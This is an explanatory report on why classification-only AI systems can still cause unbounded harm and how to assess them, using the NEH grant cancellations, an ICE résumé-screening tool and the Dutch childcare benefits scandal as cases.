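# How AI Classification Decisions Can Cause Unbounded Harm, and How to Assess It

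## What classification-only AI is and why its risk is thought to be limited

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, or gives it a score that the operator then converts into a category. The assigned category is called a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", "suspected fraud" or "no concern", "urgent" or "routine". Banks, welfare offices, hospitals and online platforms use classifiers to sort more cases than their staff could read. An AI system is classification-only when it can produce only labels and scores. It cannot write letters, move money or run other software, so people often treat it as low-risk. That is correct for some deployments, but the number of possible outputs has little to do with how much harm a wrong label can do.

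### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe classification as guessing something nobody can yet observe. It may be a future event (will this applicant repay the loan?) or a past one that nobody is sure about (was this transaction fraudulent?). Most classifiers first compute a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the case is to have the property sought. They then compare the score with a threshold, and cases above it get the label that leads to action. In a spam filter example from an introductory Google course, a message scoring 0.9995 is very likely spam and one scoring 0.0003 very likely is not, but the label for a message scoring 0.6 depends entirely on where somebody set the threshold.

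The right threshold for flagging a case depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a case has probability *p* of being fraudulent, a missed fraud does harm *M*, and a wrong accusation does harm *W*. Leaving the case alone does *pM* of harm on average and flagging it does (1 − *p*)*W*, so flagging does less harm whenever *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud is twenty times as harmful as a wrong accusation, the threshold falls to 1/21, or just under 0.05. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that medicine has used a rule of this form since 1980. Choosing values for *M* and *W* requires a value judgement that data cannot replace.

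Every case ends in one of four ways, whatever the threshold. The counts below are invented and describe a welfare office that screens 1,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent.

| | Really fraudulent | Really honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as "suspected fraud" | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

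A false positive, or wrong flag, is a case that is flagged although it lacks the property sought. The 90 honest claimants placed under suspicion here are false positives. A false negative, or missed case, has the property but is not flagged. The classifier gets 890 claims right, an accuracy of 89%. A system that never flagged anybody would get 900 right, so accuracy alone is not very informative. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed frauds but add to the 90 wrong flags, and raising it would do the reverse. The share of flagged claimants who are guilty also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have the property.

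### Language models that answer only "yes" or "no"

A large language model can write an essay, but it is a classifier when its answer is restricted to one of two words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1. Letting the model answer with the more likely word implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5, without anyone having chosen that value.

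That accident can matter a great deal. When the researchers asked MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, whether chest X-rays were normal, it labelled every one abnormal. Yet its scores ranked the images well, with a randomly chosen normal X-ray scoring higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one about 92% of the time. When the threshold was moved from 0.5 to 0.005, the model correctly labelled 94.5% of the normal images and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The default threshold could also be too low. When asked about support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the model found 99.4% of them but also reported a device in about 89% of the images that had none.

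Stating in the prompt how bad each kind of error is does not substitute for setting the threshold. Liu and colleagues gave four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the records of 768 patients and asked for one word, HIGH or LOW, on the risk of diabetes. The models internally held the information needed to rank patients by risk about as well as conventional classifiers do. But when the researchers varied how much worse a missed patient was than a false alarm, using three wordings, the answers shifted consistently in the right direction in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Arbitrary details of format can also affect the output. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes models that had to answer A or B, where swapping which letter stood for "true" changed the probability enough that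 the researchers randomised the letters throughout.

Since September 2026 companies have sold this restriction as a product. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that reads a situation, a question and a list of options that the caller supplies, and returns a probability for each option without generating any text. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) names three: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison gave OpenAI's model a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether it contained any mammals. The model returned a short record containing only a probability of 0.0. For this report's purposes these products are classifiers, and they have the same threshold problem. On yes/no questions Jev ranks cases well, but its probabilities are poorly aligned with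 a threshold of 0.5.

### The case for limited risk

Some seriously argue that classification-only AI deserves less worry than other AI. A classifier with two labels cannot draft a phishing email, invent a legal citation or leak a customer's file in its answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) includes closed output in its definition of a decision model, meaning that the probabilities cover exactly the options in the request. An engineer can therefore list every possible output before launch.

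Classification-only AI also has no tools, unlike an AI agent, which plans for itself and acts through other software. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, describes dangers in agents that are "absent from passive prediction systems", such as an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, argues that risk grows as the tools move from perceiving the world to acting on it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) likewise ties risks to safety, security and privacy to an agent's degree of autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) allows that even an agent might be safe to operate if its abilities are narrow enough, and suggests restricting its actions as a further precaution. A system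 that takes no actions would seem to meet that standard easily.

A classifier's errors are also easier to measure than an agent's. Anyone with a few thousand cases whose true answers are known can fill in the four cells of the table above, and repeat the test a month later, whereas nobody can list all the ways an agent might go wrong over a week of work. Wienholt and colleagues chose their thresholds on one set of images and reported results on another, which is routine for classifiers but much harder to arrange for agents.

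A person or a written rule usually determines what happens after the model assigns a label. The file-storage company Box, quoted in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), routes business documents automatically and sends the cases where the model is less confident to human reviewers. If the system malfunctions, the operator can turn it off and go back to sorting by hand, because the system has released nothing that must be recalled.

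Regulators also consider at least one familiar classifier low risk. The European Commission lists spam filters among the systems with minimal or no risk, for which the EU's AI Act introduces no rules, and Germany's Bundesnetzagentur does the same in *Risk levels*. (The Act also exempts some narrow tasks, which the legal step of the assessment covers.) But both regulators' pages sort systems by what people use them for, and neither treats a short list of outputs as a reason for leniency.

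### A spam filter that fails safely

Gmail's spam filter is a strong example for this argument. It moves messages it labels as spam to a folder that the user can open. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, each message there carries a warning that explains why Gmail put it in the folder, and clicking "Not spam" takes it out. The user can therefore see a wrong label, understand it and reverse it without anyone's permission, but must do so within 30 days, after which Gmail deletes the message.

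The filter has also failed on a large scale. On 24 January 2026, a temporary fault in one component caused many automatic retries, which overloaded the spam-checking systems for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes (Google, 2026). Unchecked messages carried a banner telling users to be careful. Engineers added capacity, switched off some functions and changed the retry rules. Some mail arrived late, usually by ten minutes or less, and none was lost.

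This failure was lucky in one respect, because overloaded servers produce error messages that trigger alarms. If the filter had run smoothly but put the wrong mail in the folder, no such alarm would have gone off, and users would have had to notice the mistake themselves. They could still have recovered their mail within the 30 days.

The folder, the banner and the monitoring kept the damage small, not the number of labels. Suppose an operator connected the same filter, with the same two labels and the same error rate, to a rule that closes the sender's account and passes the sender's name to other email providers. Every measurement of the classifier would stay the same, but a false positive could now make a small business lose its customers.

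### Limited outputs are not limited consequences

OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the product as suited to "questions with bounded answers". The answers are bounded, but one of the questions the page lists is which action to take next, and the answer format doesn't limit what that action is. Datadog, a software-monitoring company, uses the product to score the risk of commands that AI agents write. If such a score decides whether a command runs, a command wrongly scored as low risk could run and do anything it is capable of, even though the classifier has no tools of its own.

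Tang and Zheng distinguish uses of a decision model by the role its decision plays. The same interface can replace one step in a fixed process, steer a series of actions, judge the work of another system or produce data for research, and an error has very different consequences in each role. They also found that descriptions of these uses often omit the human reviewer who would provide reassurance. Of eleven early studies that used a decision model to replace a step in a fixed process, only one reported what happened to cases where the model's output was uncertain. The computer scientist Nicolas Papernot told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that outputs can influence other systems downstream, so lawmakers should not completely deregulate systems outside the high-impact category.

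*Classification* explains that the standard theory of classification assumes a prediction cannot change the outcome it predicts. This assumption fails when somebody acts on the prediction. For example, a college that labels a student as likely to drop out may offer help that keeps the student enrolled. A label can presumably also make the predicted outcome more likely, and a test on old, labelled data would not show this effect.

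In this report, a deployment is unbounded when the harm it can do has no limit that someone has stated in advance and the design enforces. A system with only a short list of possible outputs can still be unbounded. The harm need not be infinite or even large, and an unbounded system may run for years without hurting anyone. But if it goes wrong, nothing built into it limits the damage.

By that standard, much of ordinary administration is unbounded too, since it is always possible to trace a further consequence. A misfiled email could be a job offer, and the person who missed it could later be evicted for lack of income. No design can completely limit such chains of consequences. The definition requires only a stated limit on what the operator and anyone else who receives the label may do to a person because of it, and a mechanism that enforces that limit.

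Three quantities need such a limit: how many people the system harms, how badly it harms each of them, and for how long. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which makes the number of people and the duration easy to overlook. Considering the three separately shows what each safeguard limits. A rule that stops the system after fifty payment suspensions in a week, until a caseworker has checked them, limits how many people are harmed. A rule that lets a flag open an inquiry but never stop a payment limits how badly each person is harmed. A rule that ends suspensions after fourteen days unless someone confirms them limits how long the harm lasts. A promise that staff will monitor the results limits none of the three, because the system keeps running in the same way if they don't.

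The case for limited risk looks weaker against this list. Having few outputs limits none of the three quantities, and neither does having no tools if other people or programs act on the label. Testing on labelled data gives an error rate, but the number of people affected is that rate multiplied by the number of cases, which can be enormous. The larger models that Wienholt and colleagues timed took about 78 milliseconds per decision, or 1.1 million decisions a day on one graphics processor. At Jev's published price, labelling a million cases of 500 tokens each would cost $21. The Eticas taxonomy lists acting too fast for anyone to oversee each decision as a risk of agents, but a classifier whose labels directly trigger actions has the same property. The strongest arguments for limited risk are the human reviewer, who can limit how many errors reach people if the review works, and the off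 switch, which can limit how long errors continue if somebody notices them.

The assessor first lists the actions each label triggers and traces how other institutions use the label. The assessor then estimates how many people the classifier will wrongly flag and, if it decides who gets attention first, how much harm a missed case does. The next steps are to check for feedback, shared errors and overloaded recipients, test whether human review stops errors, and find out how long errors last and whether anyone can undo them. The assessor can use these answers to calculate an upper bound on the harm, establish how the law classifies the system, and decide which limits to add and whether to launch.

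## Listing the actions each label sets off

A label has an effect only when a person or program acts on it. The assessment therefore starts by listing the actions each label sets off, before anyone looks at error rates.

### Prediction, decision and outcome

In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) split what is often called an "AI decision" into several steps. At a school that wants fewer students to drop out, for example, a model predicts from grades how likely each student is to leave. The school turns that score into an assessment, the framework's term for a label such as "at risk of dropout". Someone then decides what to do about the labelled students, such as giving them extra advising hours. The outcome is whether they stay. The framework also includes the policy change, meaning the institution's choice of which cases the system covers, who sees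 the result and what those people may do about it.

In the paper's notation, the model's score is *R*(*X*) = E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome *Y* for a person with characteristics *X*. An accuracy test compares the score or the label with *Y*, without using the decision, *D*. The decision's effect on a person is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the difference between their outcome with the action and their outcome without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so even a very accurate model gives no information about whether acting on its labels helps or hurts.

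The same label can also lead to opposite actions. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a defendant will fail to appear for trial. One court might respond by detaining the defendant and another by offering supportive services, but the model's test results would be identical in both. Some sites that used early-warning systems for dropout reported significantly better graduation rates, while other districts found little or no effect, as one would expect if the benefit depends on what a school does with the label.

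### What to record

For each label, the assessor records who receives it, what they do in response, whether that action is automatic, how soon it follows, and which protection it removes.

The recipients of a label include programs as well as people, and anyone who can read the label even if nobody expects them to use it. Each action should be concrete enough to picture, such as "suspends the payment" rather than "supports decision-making". Asking the people who do the work helps, because process documents tend to describe what managers intended. The delay between the label and the action matters because it is the only time anyone has to catch a wrong label before it does harm.

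The protections a label removes are the easiest entry to forget, because removing them has no immediate visible effect on anyone. A label may let a case skip an inspection, shorten a notice period or remove the need for a second opinion. The assessor should therefore also fill in the entries for dull labels such as "low risk" and "routine", since these are often the labels that remove a check.

Labels lead to actions by five routes. Suppose a welfare office's classifier labels a claim "suspected fraud":

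- **Automatic execution.** Software stops the payment that night.
- **A default that someone must override.** The payment stops on Friday unless a caseworker intervenes.
- **Routing to another queue.** The claim moves to the investigators' pile and waits there.
- **Use as evidence.** An investigator cites the label in a report or a hearing.
- **Use as data for another model.** Next year's classifier learns from this year's labels.

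The routes differ in what it takes to stop a mistake. When a label triggers an action automatically, only other software can do so in time. When a label sets a default, a person has to be willing to object, which may be a burden. Raji and colleagues mention a US state law under which judges must follow a risk score's recommendation or file a reason for departing from it, so only judges who disagree have extra work. In a queue, the harm depends on how long the case waits and what the claimant has to live on meanwhile. A label used as evidence may be read months later by someone who doesn't know how the classifier works.

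A label's use as data for another model is the hardest route to see from the outside. If a court detains a defendant because of a "high risk" label, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have appeared for trial. The records used to train the next model then lack the cases that could have shown that the label was wrong.

One label often leads to several actions, some automatic and others decided by people. In a hospital, a "high risk" label for sepsis may page a nurse automatically, while the nurse and doctor decide on treatment. The page and the treatment need separate entries.

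### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the US federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut spending, chose which grants to cancel, partly by using ChatGPT.

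Grantees and scholarly associations sued. Published counts differ, so the figures here come from the judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), and from a filing by the winning side, *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (American Council of Learned Societies, 2026). The filing was written to argue one party's case, but its account of the labels closely matches the ruling's, and the government admitted several of the central facts.

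The labelling began before DOGE arrived. Executive orders of January 2025 had required agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff went through every award since January 2021 and rated its connection to these subjects "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A". On 13 March the agency sent these ratings to the two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox recorded the grants rated "high", and some of those rated "medium" or "low", simply as involving DEI.

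Fox submitted 1,162 short descriptions of the "N/A" grants to ChatGPT. He didn't submit the grant applications, which neither he nor Cavanaugh had read. He used a standard prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No" and included a brief explanation. Under this prompt, ChatGPT worked as a classifier with two labels and a comment field.

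Fox never defined DEI for the model, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. The words "at all" made this worse by setting a very low threshold that no one had discussed. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for digitising old radio tapes of the Boston Pops orchestra, for an edition of the surviving laws of classical Rome, and for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered "Yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme for veterans in West Texas to read war literature.

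McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. That is possible, but the opinion includes no test of it. ChatGPT did sometimes answer "No", and a question this vague could produce many strange answers even if ChatGPT inferred nothing about what Fox wanted.

Without a definition, nobody could have measured the classifier's errors, either. To count false positives, an evaluator needs to know which grants have the property, and here each reader had to decide what the property was. For example, Fox and the NEH's Acting Chair, Michael McDonald, disagreed about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which Black Americans were the victims. Fox thought "Yes" was right because the film focused on a single race, but McDonald didn't think the grant involved DEI.

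Fox then merged the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers into a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants, all marked "Yes". Each had a "DEI Rationale", which was either a note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's sentence, copied word for word. So 1,057 is not a count of ChatGPT's labels, although one passage of the ruling could give that impression. DOGE later widened the search to other Biden-era grants that it thought didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Its lists "to cancel" eventually included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 awarded under Biden survived.

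An action list for the four kinds of label would have looked roughly like this:

| Label | Who receives it | What they do | Automatic? | How soon | Protection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rating "high" (and some "medium" or "low") | Fox | Marks the grant "Yes" for DEI | No | Within three weeks | Any chance of a place on the "keep" list |
| Staff rating "N/A" | Fox | Puts the description to ChatGPT | No | Within three weeks | None, but the rating gives no protection either |
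| ChatGPT "Yes" | Fox, then the Acting Chair | Fox adds the grant and the rationale to the termination list | No, but no known exceptions | Notices within three weeks of the first meeting | Any chance of a place on the "keep" list |
| ChatGPT "No" | Fox | Leaves the grant off the DEI list | No | No set time | None, but most such grants were probably cancelled later |

The staff rated grants "N/A" when they had no connection to the executive orders, and those grants then went to a second classifier with a much lower threshold. An assessor would have been more likely to get this row wrong than any other, because "N/A" looks like a label that leads to no further action.

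The "Yes" label affected the cancellations in two ways. Its rationale served as evidence, because McDonald saw it in the spreadsheet as the reason for cancelling and didn't know that ChatGPT had written it. The list also served as a default, which McDonald tried to override. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling where the rationale showed no DEI component, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, and Fox sent most of the notices the next day. The notices bore McDonald's name as signatory, which DOGE staff had typed in.

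A useful entry names the person who can actually stop the action, who may not be the person who signs. An assessor working from the agency's statute would have wrongly listed "the Chair reviews and decides."

People copied ChatGPT's answers, compiled the lists and sent the letters, so no software cancelled a grant by itself. But neither Fox nor the government could point to a case in which Fox read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed and spared the grant. When a human step never changes the result, the assessor should treat the action as close to automatic. A later step covers how to test for this.

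The cancellations removed other protections besides a place on the "keep" list. The NEH had rarely ended grants before, and only when a grantee broke the terms. Federal rules also let recipients object to some terminations. According to the notices, exceptional circumstances ruled out the traditional notification process.

The losses varied from person to person. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had already received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant and lost the remaining $10,000. Elizabeth Kadetsky lost a whole $60,000 grant before it began, and alleges that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for the project. Lee Jasperse lost an entire fellowship at another institution because it depended on $30,000 of NEH money. The spreadsheet recorded how much money remained on each grant, which is a poor guide to how much losing it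 would harm the recipient.

### Did the classifier cause the harm?

ChatGPT did not cancel any grants itself, and there is a good case that using it made little difference. Fox had started looking for grants to cancel before he used it. He had searched descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", though he says he later discarded that list. McDonald testified that the aim was as clean a slate as possible. Two officials with that aim and no interest in reading applications would have found another way to list grants to cancel.

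Raji and colleagues recommend judging a system by comparing decisions made with it and without it. No such comparison exists here, but the grant counts allow a rough substitute. If 1,057 of about 1,477 listed grants carried the DEI mark, about 420 did not. About 40 other grants were kept, and Cavanaugh agreed that none of them could be a DEI grant. That makes about 460 unmarked grants, of which roughly 91% (420) were cancelled, compared with all of the marked ones. The mark therefore made cancellation certain where it was already very likely. Some of the marks came from the staff's ratings.

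This is a strong argument about cause but a much weaker reason to call the deployment safe. The deployment consists of the model, the prompt, the spreadsheet and the people who acted on it, and an assessor who leaves out the people will conclude that no classifier causes harm. ChatGPT also contributed by producing a separate reason for each grant, which made the cancellations look individually considered when nobody had considered them.

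In court, the government suggested that any viewpoint discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She found that the injury came from using the labels to decide which grants to end, and held that the government cannot treat a model's output as the act of an independent party.

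The ruling, dated 7 May 2026, found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these grounds depends on the classifier's mistakes. McMahon thought many of the labels were incoherent, but wrote that what mattered was the deliberate attempt to single out disfavoured ideas. A highly accurate classifier with a careful definition would have led to the same violation and done almost nothing to help the grantees.

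The decision comes from one trial court and concerns constitutional claims against a government, so it doesn't settle what a private company owes to people its classifier mislabels. The day after the decision, Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. The order permanently bars the government from giving any effect to the cancellations, and the NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

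### A label that let recruits skip training

When a label removes a safeguard, the people at risk may never find out, whereas the grantees knew they had lost something.

In January 2026, NBC News reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used an AI tool to scan recruits' résumés for law enforcement experience. Recruits labeled as experienced took a four-week online course instead of eight weeks of in-person training. The tool reportedly gave that label to many people without such experience, in some cases because a job title such as "compliance officer" contained the word "officer". The account relies on two unnamed officials, so it is weaker evidence than the court record on the grants.

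If the account is right, an ordinary action list could easily have missed the danger. "Experienced" is a favourable label, and a recruit who gets it takes a shorter course and has little reason to complain. The entry under "what they do" would be "enrols the recruit in the online course", which sounds harmless. The harm appears only in the last entry, which lists the protection removed, and it falls mainly on people the recruit meets later, who aren't in the data.

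A false positive is also much worse than a false negative here. It puts someone with a badge and possibly a gun into the job with half the preparation, while a false negative makes an experienced officer sit through some unnecessary weeks of training. Under the threshold rule given earlier, the tool should have required strong evidence before labelling anyone experienced, and a single word in a job title is very weak evidence. The agency could also have asked for proof of previous service before the shorter course began, instead of granting the exemption automatically.

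### Uses added after launch

An action list is accurate when the assessor finishes it, but it goes out of date as people find new uses for the labels. They usually have no reason to tell the assessor.

The NEH staff's ratings are a partial example. One of the executive orders required agencies to send the White House budget office a list of grantees funded to promote DEI, and the American Council of Learned Societies describes the ratings as work towards that kind of reporting. But McDonald testified that staff made the ratings to identify grants for potential termination, so cancellation may have been a purpose from the start. The way people used the ratings clearly changed. A scale with several levels became a single "Yes", and some grants that staff had rated "low" got the same mark as those rated "high".

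The purpose of the review also changed. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that he first understood it to be about DEI and later learned that it covered any grant that didn't fit the administration's priorities. Brett Bobley, the chief information officer who had directed the staff's review, wrote to one grantee that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening" when DOGE cancelled the award. If Bobley didn't know what the ratings were being used for, an outside assessor would have had little chance of finding out.

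Labels are easy to reuse this way because they are short, sort easily, and take seconds to copy into a new spreadsheet. People rarely copy the reasoning behind a rating along with it, so someone who receives the word "low" can't tell whether the rater meant that a connection was faint, uncertain, or too small to matter.

To make new uses easier to notice, the operator should date the list and add an entry for each new user before giving them access to the labels. A label's name can also state its purpose. "Mentions a topic in the January order" is clumsier than "high", but a person about to cancel a grant because of the label would at least see that it was never a judgement on whether the grant should end. These steps won't stop an official who is determined to use a label for something else, and they won't reveal informal uses, such as when a caseworker reads "suspected fraud" on a file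 and becomes less willing to believe the claimant.

Even a careful list will leave out some uses of the labels. This is tolerable when the operator controls every copy of the labels and can say who reads them. Otherwise, the list covers only the known actions, and the deployment has no limit on what a label may lead to.

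## Following a label into other institutions

People often treat a label from another institution as stronger evidence than it is, and they may keep it after the operator has corrected the mistake.

### How a label hardens

Suppose a welfare office flags claims that score above 0.60, and one claim scores 0.62. The office records only "suspected fraud" in its database and sends a list of suspects to the housing department. Housing staff can't see that this claim barely passed the threshold, or how often the classifier is wrong. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 claims, 90 of the 170 flagged claimants were honest. A housing officer who assumed that everyone on such a list had committed fraud would be wrong about more than half of them.

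A recipient who sees a label without a score may also assume that somebody has investigated. From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax administration kept a register of possible fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), a Dutch parliamentary inquiry report, describes how staff recorded proven fraud in it alongside unchecked tips and cases where investigators had found no fraud. About 4,500 employees had access, and counter staff could see only whether a person was listed. The Dutch data protection authority thought it conceivable that staff regarded everyone on the register as a potential fraudster.

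Copies of one label can also look like independent evidence. In the example of 1,000 claims, the classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 8. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. If another office hears of the flag from two sources and counts it twice, it gets odds of 64 to 9, or about 88%. The second report adds no information about the claimant, but counting it makes fraud look very likely when it is slightly less likely than not. The tax administration's own 2019 assessment of the FSV warned of this problem, because being listed in the register itself counted as a risk signal.

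Correcting a record in one database doesn't correct copies held elsewhere. In 2015 the tax administration deleted Dutch citizens' second nationalities from its central database of personal details, but the system that paid allowances had its own copy, which still held the second nationalities of 110,000 citizens in January 2020. The FSV also kept outdated suspicions, because staff didn't always record that an investigation had cleared somebody. People stayed in the register for almost five years on average. The tax administration didn't tell them they were in it, so they had no chance to object.

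A wrong label can also lead to other labels that are accurate. If a wrong fraud flag stops somebody's benefits and they miss a rent payment, the landlord's record of this is accurate. A credit agency may then lower the tenant's score because of the missed payment, which may lead a bank to refuse them a loan (the SCHUFA ruling, covered in the legal step, concerned lenders' reliance on such scores). Withdrawing the fraud flag gives the credit agency no obvious reason to change anything, because its record contains no error.

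### Tracing the copies

The assessor starts with the ways a label can leave the operator, such as scheduled data transfers, search access, exported spreadsheets, emails and legal duties to report. The assessor then asks each recipient which fields it received, which it stored, what it does with them, and who gets them next. The same questions go to the next recipients, and each route is followed until a recipient doesn't pass the label on or won't answer. If a recipient won't answer, the harm by that route has no known limit.

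Interviews miss informal copies, so it also helps to follow real cases. The assessor can choose twenty labels from the previous year, including several that the operator later withdrew, and search for the labelled people in every system that may have received the labels. The withdrawn labels are the most useful because they show whether corrections reach those systems. A recipient can find other copies by working backwards, picking twenty people it refused or investigated and looking up where its suspicion came from.

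For a shared database, the assessor needs to know who can add, read, change, export and delete entries, and whether another institution could restore a deleted label from its own copy. Recipients that look up the label each time will see a correction immediately, but those that store a copy must be notified separately. The assessor also needs access logs to trace copies. The FSV had no adequate logs, and some staff could export entries to Word or Excel, so nobody can now establish where all the copies are.

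The Dutch government also lost track of the scores from its risk model for allowances. In December 2021 it told parliament that officials hadn't used the model in one group of fraud investigations. It corrected this four months later, according to the Tweede Kamer report. A screening team had added the scores to its assessments, which it could share with investigators. Officials had also used the scores to propose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. They gave these agencies an official-sounding reason for choosing an address, "risk childcare allowance" or "risk housing allowance", but not the scores, so the agencies had no number to question.

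### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Parents in the Netherlands can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration's benefits department pays it in advance, based partly on the parents' own estimates, and settles the amount later. In 2011 the department had about 1,100 to 1,200 staff, half of them temporary, and made nearly 8 million payments a month across all its allowances.

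In 2012 the department began planning a model to check applications before payment, and it chose the consultancy Deloitte to design one that could learn from past cases. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported on allowance fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later officials decided to speed up the work, and staff developed, tested and launched the model between 27 and 30 April. According to the Tweede Kamer report, they wrote no functional design and didn't assess the effects on privacy. Experienced employees suggested the features, and nobody tested whether these predicted errors or fraud. In 2016 Deloitte noted that the department wasn't retraining the model regularly and that its staff didn't understand the scores.

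Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the model scored applications by their "risk of inaccuracy". It was originally meant to find mistakes, but the department also used it against fraud. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021), the model had about 20 criteria, including income. It also considered whether the applicant was a single parent and, until October 2018, whether the applicant was Dutch. Another criterion was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. If the government issued the number long after the person's birth, the person had probably immigrated, so this criterion could indicate a migration background even when the model didn't use nationality.

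A high score sent the application to an employee for a manual check. According to figures the department compiled in 2019, about 82% of households in the highest-risk group had an income under €20,000, compared with 7% of the rest, and 87% of the applicants were single, compared with 14%. Families with low incomes receive the largest allowances, which explains part of the difference. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. On average, the tax office selected parents of foreign descent for checks up to twice as often as other parents, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

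These checks were very demanding. Parents had to supply contracts, invoices, records of hours, payslips and bank statements, some of which the department then lost. Roeland Cooijmans, a judge who heard such cases, told the inquiry that he had seen the department cut an allowance to zero because a child's address or postcode was missing. Under this "all-or-nothing" approach, the department reclaimed the whole allowance even when parents had spent most of it on childcare. The debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and some exceeded €100,000.

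The standard payment plan divided the full debt into 24 monthly instalments. Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who testified, had to pay €2,500 a month, which was more than she earned. A personal plan would have set the instalments by what a parent could afford, and after 24 months the state would have stopped actively collecting the rest. But parents given a second label, "intent or gross negligence", could not get a personal plan. From 2012 to 2019, the tax administration gave that label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people who had asked for one.

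The size of the debt largely determined whom officials considered for this label. From July 2013 the national collection centre allowed personal plans for debts below a set amount and assessed people with larger debts for intent or gross negligence. For almost two weeks in February 2016 it skipped this assessment to clear a backlog and labelled everyone whose debt passed certain limits, such as €3,000 a year for childcare. About 990 people got the label in that period. A missing postcode could therefore create a large debt, which could lead officials to treat the parent as a fraudster. In 2020 the government reviewed a sample of 110 files and found that 94% of the labels didn't meet that year's standards, mostly because the files contained too little to support the labels.

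The tax administration also refused, without examining the case, to take part in a voluntary debt settlement for anyone who owed more than €10,000 and had a fraud entry in the FSV, the "intent or gross negligence" label, or both. The last resort was a court-ordered settlement, which required the debts to have arisen in good faith. Officials seized wages and household goods. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who headed the highest court for these cases, testified that collection could go as far as the forced sale of homes. The tax administration often told judges that parents would get a personal plan when these parents didn't qualify for one.

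The tax administration wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds between 2012 and 2018 (Bouwmeester, 2023, *System failure in the digital welfare state*). Some of their marriages ended. Authorities also took hundreds of children from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*. Courts and child protection services usually remove a child for several reasons, so this figure doesn't establish how many children would have stayed at home if their parents had kept the allowance.

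### The inquiries and the compensation

The first parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and blamed lawmakers and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

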